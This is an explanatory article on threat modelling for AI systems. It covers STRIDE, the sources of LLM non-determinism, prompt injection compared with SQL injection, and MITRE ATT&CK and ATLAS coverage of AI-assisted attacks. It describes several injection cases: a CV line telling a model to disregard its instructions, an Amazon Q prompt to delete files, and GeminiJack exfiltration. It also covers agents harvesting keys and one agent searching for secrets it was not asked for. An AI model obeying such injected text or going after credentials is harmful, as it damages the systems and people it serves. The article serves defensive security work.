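# Threat modelling for AI systems whose behaviour varies

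## What is threat modelling, and what changes when a component's behaviour varies?

Threat modelling is a structured search for what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it and what to do about it. A team usually does it with a diagram and a list of questions, ideally while the design is still easy to change. The team records the result in a threat model, which describes the system, the threats to it, the planned defences and the remaining risk. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by a group of practitioners, defines the activity as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". A threat here means an action that can cause harm. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* gives the example of a programming interface that lets anyone connect and run commands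 without authentication. Some security people also use the word for the attacker.

Threat modelling took shape at Microsoft from about 1999, around software in which the same request takes the same path through the code every time. A language model, a program trained to continue text, does not fit that description well. In its guidance on AI systems, Microsoft now says that generative AI is probabilistic, meaning one input can produce different outputs, and that teams therefore have to consider a range of behaviour that includes rare and severe failures. A part of a system that can respond differently to the same request is called a non-deterministic component.

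### The four questions

Most current methods work through four questions. The team describes the system ("What are we working on?"), looks for threats to it ("What can go wrong?"), decides how to respond to each threat ("What are we going to do about it?") and reviews its own work ("Did we do a good job?"). The wording comes from Adam Shostack, a consultant who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) says the wording was developed between 2006 and 2014, and he defends almost every word of it. "We" replaced an earlier "you", which had made the security staff seem like outsiders. "Working on" limits the analysis to the team's current work, whereas "building" would encourage a team to reopen decisions about the whole system.

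A team can answer the third question by mitigating a risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. In Shostack's example, a signup process collects photographs of identity documents that nobody looks at again, and the sensible answer may be to stop collecting them. The Manifesto's version of the fourth question uses the phrase "good enough job", which Shostack thinks suits beginners but takes attention away from the long run.

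Teams commonly answer the first question with a data flow diagram. It shows the people and outside systems that exchange data with the system, the processes that handle the data, and the stores that hold it, with arrows for the flows between them. Stellar's *How do we model threats?*, a guide for developers on a blockchain network, also asks for the areas of control and the places where one part of a system trusts another. A trust boundary is a line on the diagram where data or control passes between parts trusted to different degrees.

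For example, a dental clinic might have a booking website. Patients use a browser to reach a booking server, which reads and writes a database of appointments and sends reminders through an outside text-message company. One trust boundary runs between the browser and the server, because anyone on the internet can send the server anything. Another runs between the clinic and the message company, which is under different management and receives patients' telephone numbers.

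To answer the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Each type is the loss of a property the system should have. The team asks about all six wherever data crosses a boundary.

| Threat type | Property lost | At the dental clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone guesses a password and logs in as another patient |
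| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a booking on its way to the server, and the clinic records the wrong day |
| Repudiation | Accountability | A patient denies having cancelled, and the server has kept no log |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A page lists other patients' names and treatments |
| Denial of service | Availability | A script reserves every free appointment |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A patient opens the receptionist's page and edits the diary |

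Suppose the clinic deals with the last of these by having the server check each user's role before it shows the receptionist's page. To test this, someone logs in as a patient, requests the page and is refused. The tester can rely heavily on that one refusal because the next patient's request will run through the same code. Ordinary software can also behave irregularly, for example because of timeouts or races between simultaneous requests, but an access check of this kind should refuse patients every time.

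STRIDE gives types of threat, and the team has to think of the specific threats itself. Specific attacks or defences are listed in catalogues, which are public and versioned. Attack catalogues arrange their entries by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at one stage, such as gaining access or taking data out, and by technique, a way of achieving that aim, with its own identifier. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains three relevant catalogues. ATT&CK records attacker behaviour observed against company networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems. ATLAS uses the same structure for attacks on AI systems. D3FEND lists defensive techniques and links them to attacks that involve the same digital objects, such as files and credentials. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine places ATLAS under the second of the four questions and treats D3FEND as the complement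 to ATT&CK, but warns that a taxonomy alone is insufficient.

### Five sources of variation

Variation enters an AI system at several places, and an operator controls some of them much better than others. Simply calling the system "random", as people often do, is therefore too coarse for a threat model.

**Random sampling of outputs.** A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

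p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high temperature spreads it out. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first token has a probability of 0.869 at temperature 0.5, 0.637 at 1 and 0.453 at 2. The software then draws a token using a pseudo-random number generator. At temperature zero, it usually skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token.

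**Numerical differences between runs.** A model run at temperature zero should give the same text each time, but often it doesn't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 engineering report, identifies the main cause as varying batch sizes, rather than the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Servers group requests from many users into batches, and the routines that do the arithmetic choose their order of addition according to the batch size. One user's token scores thus depend slightly on how busy the server is, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can determine which is chosen.

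Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), gpt-4o-mini gave differing outputs at temperature zero about a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth. Both models are old and small, and these rates may not apply to current ones. The effect is well documented. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites earlier work that found it in code generation, and that found differences large enough to undermine benchmark results.

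**Unannounced updates.** A provider can change the system behind a model's name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that materially affects behaviour without public disclosure, including changes to system prompts, safety classifiers and routing that leave the model's weights alone. They found that the name deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while the system behind it went through ten documented releases.

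Outsiders can sometimes detect such changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months and tested whether the average probabilities of the first reply token had shifted. On 14 endpoints at one provider, Fireworks, the test flagged nine likely changes, or 2.2 per endpoint per year. The test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of the nine may have been harmless. Chauvin and colleagues also mention three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on X ran with a modified system prompt. Grok's maker blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

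**Changing context.** A model receives more than the user's question. In Hydari and Iqbal's running example, a customer-support assistant handling a refund dispute also receives the conversation so far, the retrieved refund policy, the account history and a list of available tools. If the search returns a different document or the memory has gained an entry, the model answers a different prompt even though the customer typed the same words. This source of variation differs from the first three for security because outsiders can often write part of the context. Microsoft therefore treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right.

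An agent is a model connected to tools, so its outputs cause actions. Small differences between runs grow as the agent acts. Hydari and Iqbal describe two runs of the support assistant that diverge by a few tokens, so that one looks up the order and the other escalates the case to a human. The tool's result then goes into the next prompt, and the runs have different histories from that point. A data-analysis agent might select customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active or pending" in another, which changes the query's result. Timeouts, retries and live databases can also change a run's path, even when the model's output is the same.

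### Which sources can an operator switch off?

The answer depends mostly on whether the operator runs the model on its own machines or rents it through a provider's interface.

| Source | Operator runs the model | Operator rents the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Yes, with temperature zero; a fixed seed makes it repeatable | Only where the provider offers the setting |
| Numerical differences | Yes, with special routines and some loss of speed | Generally no |
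| Unannounced updates | Yes, by keeping weights and software fixed | Partly, by requesting a dated version |
| Changing context | In tests, by replaying a saved context | In tests, by replaying a saved context |
| Choice of path | In tests, by replaying recorded tool results; in service, only by narrowing the choices | The same, as far as the model's own output repeats |

The usual advice to set the temperature to zero can't be followed on some recent hosted models. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers, says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature or the two related sampling controls, and that the gateway ignores them. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same removal. A test suite that requests temperature zero through OpenRouter would therefore run without an error, but the model might still sample its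 outputs. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message indicating that a GPT-5 model accepted only the default temperature of 1. Braintrust, which sells testing software, advises customers to send a temperature to GPT-5.1 and later models only when they have set the reasoning effort to none.

Numerical differences can be removed, but the software then runs more slowly. When Thinking Machines replaced the routines with ones whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first repeatable version and 42 after some tuning. Customers of a hosted service can rarely choose the slower, repeatable software.

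Pinning a dated model version gives customers some protection against updates. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, five documented a version that customers could pin, and none gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. They also note that setting a seed or a temperature of zero reduces variation only within a fixed version. Pinning is also temporary. OpenAI lists both gpt-5.4-nano and its dated version of March 2026 for shutdown on 1 April 2027. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) propose that customers keep written rules for how the model may behave and refuse any update that fails tests against them. This works when customers can choose when to adopt an update.

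### Why repeatable output does not settle the matter

If a model gives one fixed answer to each exact prompt, debugging is easier, and Hydari and Iqbal recommend such runs for regression tests and for reconstructing incidents. The security problem remains, because an attacker can send a slightly different prompt, which may produce a different answer.

Researchers knew that small input changes could alter the output of image and spam classifiers before language models became common. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, guidance for Microsoft's own engineers, describe attackers who modify an input until the classifier returns the label they want. The altered sample can look like random noise to a human. This attack doesn't require the classifier to be random. Language models are also sensitive to small changes. *Quantifying non deterministic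 drift in large language models* reports that variability rose markedly when the experimenters perturbed the prompts. Repeatability may help the attacker, since a prompt that works once will keep working while the rest of the context stays the same. Marshall and colleagues note that if an attack transfers from one model to another, the attacker can rehearse offline and leave no suspicious traffic.

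The second, more fundamental reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows the attacker. The injection is direct when the attacker types into the system and indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or message. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). Recruitment software asks a model to score each applicant's CV, and one applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its previous instructions and approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text. David C argues that inside the model there is no distinction between instruction and data, "only ever 'next token'".

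The comparison in his title is with the best-known flaw of web software. At the dental clinic, a careless programmer might build a database command by pasting in whatever the receptionist types as a surname:

`SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE surname = 'Okafor'`

Someone who enters `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early. The rest of the entry becomes part of the command, its condition is true for every row, and the database returns every appointment. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the server sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and sends the surname separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it processes the value, so it treats the whole entry as a surname to search for. The protection holds for every possible entry, including ones that no tester has thought of.

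A prompt has no equivalent of the placeholder. Developers can mark untrusted text as data, train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, or run a detector over incoming documents. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. He is particularly wary of filters for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. These measures do make attacks less likely to succeed. A team can then report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded in a stated test, but this is a much weaker claim than a parameterised query supports. The Infosecurity Magazine piece calls this a statistical security assurance and adds that even the statistics carry large uncertainty.

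David C thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. His argument rests on how current models work, so it does not rule out a future design that keeps the two kinds of text apart. It also concerns only the model, not the rest of the system. He recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. He finds one such rule attractive, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have no access to any tool that a stranger may not use. The clinic's tester could check this rule in the old way, by attempting a forbidden action and confirming that the system refuses it.

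Only some of the residual risk in AI systems comes from non-determinism, though Microsoft's guidance calls residual risk an expected property of it. A perfectly repeatable model with the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV in one prompt would still carry the risk of injection, so a team that makes its model repeatable should not mark that threat as closed.

### The case for ordinary threat modelling

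Some reasonably argue that the novelty is overstated. Most components of an AI product are familiar, such as the web server, the database, the credential store and the code that calls the tools. Marshall and colleagues began their 2019 guidance by saying that "Traditional security threat mitigation is more important than ever", because failures there help enable attacks specific to AI. In their example, a company trains a model on oil-futures prices from a trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website by SQL injection and alters the prices, and the model learns from them. The same kind of flaw as the clinic's, this time in someone else's system, allows an attack on training data. The Grok incidents also support this view, since unauthorised changes to a production setting by staff are a matter of access control and review.

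Marshall and colleagues went further and matched each AI attack to a traditional one. They compared controlling a classifier's answers to gaining elevated privileges remotely, and recovering private training data to covert information disclosure. On that reading, STRIDE needs little change, and Shostack's four questions need none, since he wrote them to apply to anything from crossing a busy street to running a company.

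The Infosecurity Magazine piece disagrees, arguing that STRIDE assumed deterministic software and that AI systems also need new frameworks. Several adapted versions of STRIDE try to meet that need. The two positions are closer than they sound, because even Marshall and colleagues, who wrote before language-model agents were in wide use, added new threats and new trust boundaries around training data. Their argument is sound for the server, the database and the credentials, where one refused request is still good evidence that a control works. STRIDE's six threat types can still help a team think of threats to the model itself, but the team can seldom eliminate them. It has to limit what the model's output can cause and measure how often attacks succeed.

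## What does a catalogue of ordinary computer attacks say about an AI system?

Much of ATT&CK applies unchanged to the ordinary parts of an AI product, such as its accounts, keys, rented servers and databases, but it covers the model itself only thinly. Prompt injection became a technique only in version 20, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026.

### How MITRE organises the catalogue

A team working on an AI product will mostly use Enterprise, the ATT&CK matrix for company systems, including cloud services. Each column is a tactic, and each cell in it is a technique for that tactic. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid for version 20, gives the example of phishing, a technique for Initial Access with separate sub-techniques for malicious attachments and malicious links. A technique that serves several tactics appears in several columns. Rees warns against reading the columns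 as a timeline, because attackers skip stages and go back to earlier ones.

MITRE also records who used each technique and what defenders can do about it. The totals below come from MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the release notes for version 20.

| Type of record | What it describes | Number in Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | An attacker's aim at one stage | 15 |
| Technique | A way of achieving a tactic | 227 |
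| Sub-technique | A specific variant of a technique | 479 |
| Group | Attackers whom analysts track under one name | 178 |
| Software | Malware, or a tool that attackers use | 842 |
| Campaign | One operation over a limited period | 57 |
| Mitigation | A measure against one or more techniques | 44 |
| Detection strategy | An approach to noticing a technique | 703 |
| Analytic | A specific check within a detection strategy | 1,770 |
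| Data component | A kind of record that a check needs, such as logins | 106 |

MITRE introduced detection strategies in version 18 of ATT&CK, in October 2025, as SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reported. The mitigations are general because 44 of them have to cover 706 techniques and sub-techniques.

MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as "grounded in real-world observations". An attack therefore normally enters ATT&CK after someone has seen attackers use it, and a laboratory demonstration carries less weight. This keeps out speculation but delays new entries. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) noted that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, had already named prompt injection the top risk for language-model applications. ATT&CK had no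 such technique for another six months, so a threat's absence from the catalogue is not enough reason for a team to drop it.

MITRE also catalogues behaviour rather than the tools behind it. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but does not change the underlying actions. For example, the technique is still phishing when a criminal has a model write the email.

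### One entry, field by field

Valid Accounts is a useful first entry because it applies to almost every system. It covers attackers who log in with working credentials, whether they stole, guessed or found them.

| Field | Content for Valid Accounts |
|---|---|
| Identifier | T1078; sub-techniques add a suffix, as in T1078.003 |
| Tactics | Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Stealth |
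| Sub-techniques | Four: default, domain, local and cloud accounts |
| Platforms | The kinds of system where it works, including Windows, Linux and cloud services |
| Procedure examples | Groups, software and campaigns that have used it, with published sources |
| Mitigations | General measures, such as multi-factor authentication |
| Detection | A strategy with analytics that draw on records such as logins |
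| Version | The entry's own version number, separate from the catalogue's |

An attacker can use one stolen password for all four tactics: to get in, to come back later, to gain more rights if the account is a powerful one, and to avoid notice, since the login looks normal. A team can use the procedure examples to check whether attackers interested in its industry have used the technique, and the platforms field to rule out techniques that can't apply to its machines.

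At the dental clinic, the team would list every account that the booking server accepts. The receptionist has one, and the server uses one to connect to the database. People tend to forget accounts that belong to programs, and AI products have many of them because each tool that a model can call usually needs its own credentials. The catalogue entry doesn't give the probability that an attack will succeed or the harm it would do, so the team has to estimate both.

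### Where the coverage is good

**Accounts and keys.** In November 2026, Microsoft described an intrusion that used ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing framework in which language models direct the tools. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) retells the case. An agent searched public code on GitHub, found an application's secret and used it to sign in to Microsoft's identity service as that application. Five minutes after starting the search, it began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a store for keys and passwords. ATT&CK classes these steps as searching open websites (T1593) and using a valid account (T1078), and a human attacker who took the same steps would get the same two identifiers.

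Many companies reach the models they rent through a gateway that holds keys for several providers. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that Amazon set out decoy servers and caught agents collecting such keys between October and mid-November 2026. The agents tried default administrator passwords, exposed configuration files and known software flaws. In the catalogue, the passwords fall under Valid Accounts and the flaws under Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190). Amazon could not verify every outcome in the agents' records, so the campaign is better evidence of the attackers' methods than of their results.

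**Cloud hosting.** Attackers also break into cloud accounts to run language models at the owner's expense. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several such cases in 2026. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. ATT&CK lists techniques for changing a victim's cloud machines (T1578), running commands through cloud administration tools (T1651) and planting a modified system image (T1525).

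Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) covers attackers who tamper with a product before its users receive it, and Poisoned Pipeline Execution (T1677) covers attacks through the automated systems that build software. In July 2025, an update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, carried a prompt that told the agent to delete files and shut down cloud servers. T1195 covers how the prompt arrived but not what a model does after reading it.

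**Data stores.** In an incident Cloudflare investigated, attackers held an access token that had no rate limit and could be used from anywhere. They made about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour, although Cloudflare did not confirm that the requests succeeded. ATT&CK covers data collection and automated exfiltration (T1020). The usual defences, such as narrower tokens and rate limits, apply whether the database holds appointments or a model's reference documents.

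Rees lists eleven platforms for filtering the matrix, from Windows to software as a service, and none is a model or an agent. A team that wants entries on corrupted training data or stolen model weights will look to ATLAS.

### Attacks on AI, with AI and through AI

News reports use "AI attack" for three situations, which can overlap but need different responses. In an attack on an AI system, the attacker wants something the system has, such as its model, keys or computing quota. In an attack that uses AI, the attacker uses a model of their own, and the victim may have no AI. In an attack through an AI system, the attacker manipulates the victim's model to reach files, accounts or servers that the model can access.

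| Incident | On AI | Using AI | Through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model quota from cloud customers | Yes | Not reported | No |
| ARTEX agent at the Azure Key Vault | No | Yes | No |
| Agents collecting keys from AI gateways | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malicious prompt in the Amazon Q update | No | Not reported | Yes |
| GeminiJack, with instructions hidden in shared documents | No | Not reported | Yes |

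In the GeminiJack case, an attacker placed instructions in a Google document or calendar entry. When a company's AI search retrieved the item, the instructions made it send data to an outside server. Such an attack can also spread. In the Morris II demonstration by researchers, a prompt in an email entered an assistant's database, and the assistant wrote further emails that contained the prompt and sensitive information.

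The clinic has to consider attackers who use AI even if its website contains none. Their techniques are almost the same as those of other attackers. Google found that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" and that the new problem was speed and scale. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes established groups that used the ARTEX framework to speed up their existing work. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents broke into systems with standard tools.

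A test by GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, supports the same conclusion. GitGuardian gave an ARTEX agent a simulated code repository containing nine planted credentials. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them, using the same search commands developers use every day. It looked for secrets even when the prompt had not mentioned them. The model declined to use what it found, so the test covers only discovery.

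An attack through AI has more preconditions in the victim's system. The clinic would be exposed if it had a model that read text from outsiders and could also reach something valuable. The team can find this threat on its data flow diagram by following untrusted text to the model and the model's output to its tools.

### What version 20 added

In its notes, MITRE announces both AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques. The two clearest additions are Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699). Rees shows both under Execution, the tactic for getting an attacker's commands to run. This placement makes sense because a model may act on a sentence in a document much as a computer acts on a line of code. Both identifiers are useful for classifying attacks on AI systems and attacks through them.

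*MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news report, also lists the removal of data through AI agents among the additions. Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696), under Stealth, is also new, though its name doesn't mention AI. The catalogue already included two related techniques. Query Public AI Services (T1682) is a form of reconnaissance, so it belongs with attacks that use AI. Generate Content (T1683) is broad enough to include text that an attacker produces with a model.

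Version 20 also has a campaign record for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. This appears to be the operation that Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes. The operation ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and reached a municipal water utility. Gambit Security, which recovered the attacker's materials, found substantial evidence that the attacker had used Claude and GPT models for core parts of the intrusion. The victims' own use of AI played no reported part in the attack.

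### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is the largest published attempt to describe AI-assisted attacks in ATT&CK's terms. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK version 18, then the current version. This gave 13,873 observations across 482 distinct techniques and all 14 of that version's tactics. About 99% of the observations belonged to the Enterprise matrix.

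Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Malware development (T1587.001) appeared in 560 accounts (67%). Only 54 (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, reflects the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Claude itself graded the skill from the person's prompts and use of tools.
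- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, reflects how far the model could enable the harm and how easily the interface allows automation.
- Impact, up to 30 points, reflects actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

Security formulas often multiply factors such as threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, to catch cases where one factor was missing. Suppose someone openly sets out to do harm and builds working malware, but has no known victim. Their account gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, which makes 60 if the points are added and zero if they are multiplied. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

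The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the score was 0.27, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), which reprints the company's summary, adds that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Lateral movement was a better guide. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample.

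The highest-scoring actor, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, ran an espionage campaign that the company reported in November 2025. GTG-1002 scored 100 and used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. The median actor used 16 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk actors used a range comparable to GTG-1002's, and several low-risk ones used more than 30. GTG-1002 had connected Claude Code, a coding agent, to standard penetration-testing tools. The agent mapped the victims' services, exploited a flaw in a web server, collected keys and used them to move through the cloud network. It chose what to probe next without waiting for an operator, although a human directed the final download of data.

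Guru and colleagues attribute the high score to this orchestration, in which the attackers let an agent link many stages together. That is plausible, but the score can't establish it, because orchestration isn't scored separately and a total of 100 also requires full marks for impact. GTG-1002 could have earned those marks by compromising governments in several countries. The study also describes only one actor of this kind in detail.

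The sample limits what anyone can conclude about attackers in general. Anthropic chose the accounts from those of its own users that it had caught and had enough detail to map. People who avoided detection or used another company's model are missing. The data also cover only what people asked Claude to do, so an attacker who moved through a network by hand would have no lateral movement on record. The share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed.

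Manipulation of cloud infrastructure was relatively rare in the sample, but cloud accounts and keys were prominent targets in the later intrusions that Microsoft, Google and Amazon described in late 2026, which suggests another gap. Because the study is about attackers who use AI, it also gives a team very little information about which techniques attackers use against an AI product.

### Does autonomous orchestration have an identifier now?

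All 13,873 observations fitted existing ATT&CK categories. Guru and colleagues nevertheless argue that ATT&CK had no identifier for the most important behaviour, an agent running a whole attack, changing course in real time and acting without a human. MITRE has since expanded ATT&CK, so their claim needs checking against version 20.

MITRE's catalogue still appears to have no identifier for orchestration. Version 19 had 222 Enterprise techniques and 475 sub-techniques, and version 20 has five more techniques and four more sub-techniques. MITRE's notes list no retired Enterprise techniques, and Rees also counts nine additions. Three of the five new techniques are the two kinds of prompt injection and Anti-Automation Evasion. The Japanese report mentions two more, the removal of data through AI agents and the theft of app-specific passwords, which would complete the five. The new sub-techniques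 belong to Anti-Automation Evasion, Stage Capabilities and Disable or Modify Tools, and none of these is an obvious place for orchestration. The campaign record for the Mexican breach can describe an AI-assisted operation as a whole, but it does not give other analysts an identifier for the behaviour.

It is less clear whether MITRE should add an entry for orchestration. Guru and colleagues want new categories that cut across the matrix and cover agents' decisions, and they say that Anthropic is discussing the matter with MITRE. One argument against an entry is that ATT&CK has never had an identifier for a human operator's decision about what to try next, and the matrix leaves out order and speed for every attacker. An entry would also be hard to use if defenders could not observe orchestration, though sometimes they can. Google says that the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity"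 and leave traces in traffic and code, and Dekel and Fakterman also found distinct traces. Beckwith's opinion article *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* (2026) calls for detection that looks at behaviour as well as traditional indicators. A detection strategy for such traces would fit ATT&CK's existing structure better than a technique called "autonomy".

For a team writing a threat model, the time available to respond matters more than the missing identifier. The agent at the Azure Key Vault sent requests in the wrong format, then corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later. The FBI reported that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Revoking leaked keys every morning is a sensible defence against Valid Accounts, but it would have been far too slow in a case where the agent needed five minutes.

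## What does a catalogue of attacks on AI add?

ATLAS covers the training data, the model, and the text and tools that an agent works with, all of which ATT&CK barely covers. Its standard of evidence is also looser. MITRE draws on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by AI red teams, who attack systems to test them, so an attack can enter ATLAS before any criminal has used it. Prompt injection had an entry in ATLAS at least a year before it had one in ATT&CK.

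### From 2021 to monthly releases

MITRE built ATLAS on ATT&CK's list of tactics. According to MITRE's early release notes, *October 2021* (2021), ATLAS then had 16 tactics, 14 of them from ATT&CK. It has 16 again today, but the creation dates in the current data suggest that MITRE cut the imported tactics to ten in January 2022 and restored the other four one or two at a time, ending with Lateral Movement in October 2025.

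| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2.0, October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 15 |
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 70 | – | – |

The November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide that cites MITRE's change log. For May 2026, AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of MITRE's data, gives 101 techniques, and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* gives about 170 including sub-techniques. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (August 2026) also gives 170, evidently including sub-techniques, along with 35 mitigations and 57 case studies.

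MITRE (2026) publishes the catalogue, ATLAS, as a data file, and version 2026.07 includes changes up to 31 July 2026. MITRE has released a new version every month since the spring, so a threat model that cites ATLAS should give the version number.

The catalogue gained 18 techniques between September and November 2025. Much of this growth came from organised effort by contributors, as attackers are unlikely to have invented 18 techniques in two months. Much of that effort came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started with its member companies in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with helping to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. They thank sixteen companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and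 five banks.

Members contributed evidence as well as new entries. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) describes material that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton gathered on membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In one example, researchers recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for $200 in query costs, then used membership inference to separate the genuine ones from text the model had made up. In September 2024, the project also opened a website where trusted organisations exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. More recently, it wrote scripts that imitate prompt injection against company chatbots. MITRE plans to release the scripts for Caldera, its software for rehearsing attacks.

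### Two tactics that ATT&CK lacks

Fourteen of the sixteen tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist because an attacker can learn about a model and prepare an attack on it without breaking into anything.

**AI Model Access** covers the ways an attacker can reach a model. An attacker may have full knowledge of the model's internals, send it requests through a programming interface, use a product that contains it, or enter the physical place where it collects its data, such as a street that a camera records. In ordinary security, access usually means that the attacker has got past a control, but a member of the public who opens a chatbot has a form of model access that the operator intended.

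**AI Attack Staging** is preparation aimed at a particular model. An attacker might train a stand-in for the target model, called a proxy, or craft inputs that the target will misread. MITRE notes that some of this work happens offline, which makes it hard to mitigate.

ATLAS also gives the shared tactics a different emphasis. Lateral Movement extends to model registries, vector databases and training pipelines, and Defense Evasion mainly covers evading security software that uses AI. Each technique has a platform field, whose possible values are predictive AI (such as classifiers), generative AI, agentic AI and enterprise (ordinary company systems). A team without an agent can therefore skip the entries that apply only to agents.

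Some ATLAS entries also cite an ATT&CK technique. Valid Accounts, for example, cites the ATT&CK entry of the same name. ATT&CK may still have a relevant technique when an entry cites none. The entry for compromised AI software cites Amazon's bulletin on the Amazon Q update but no ATT&CK technique, although ATT&CK's Supply Chain Compromise applies.

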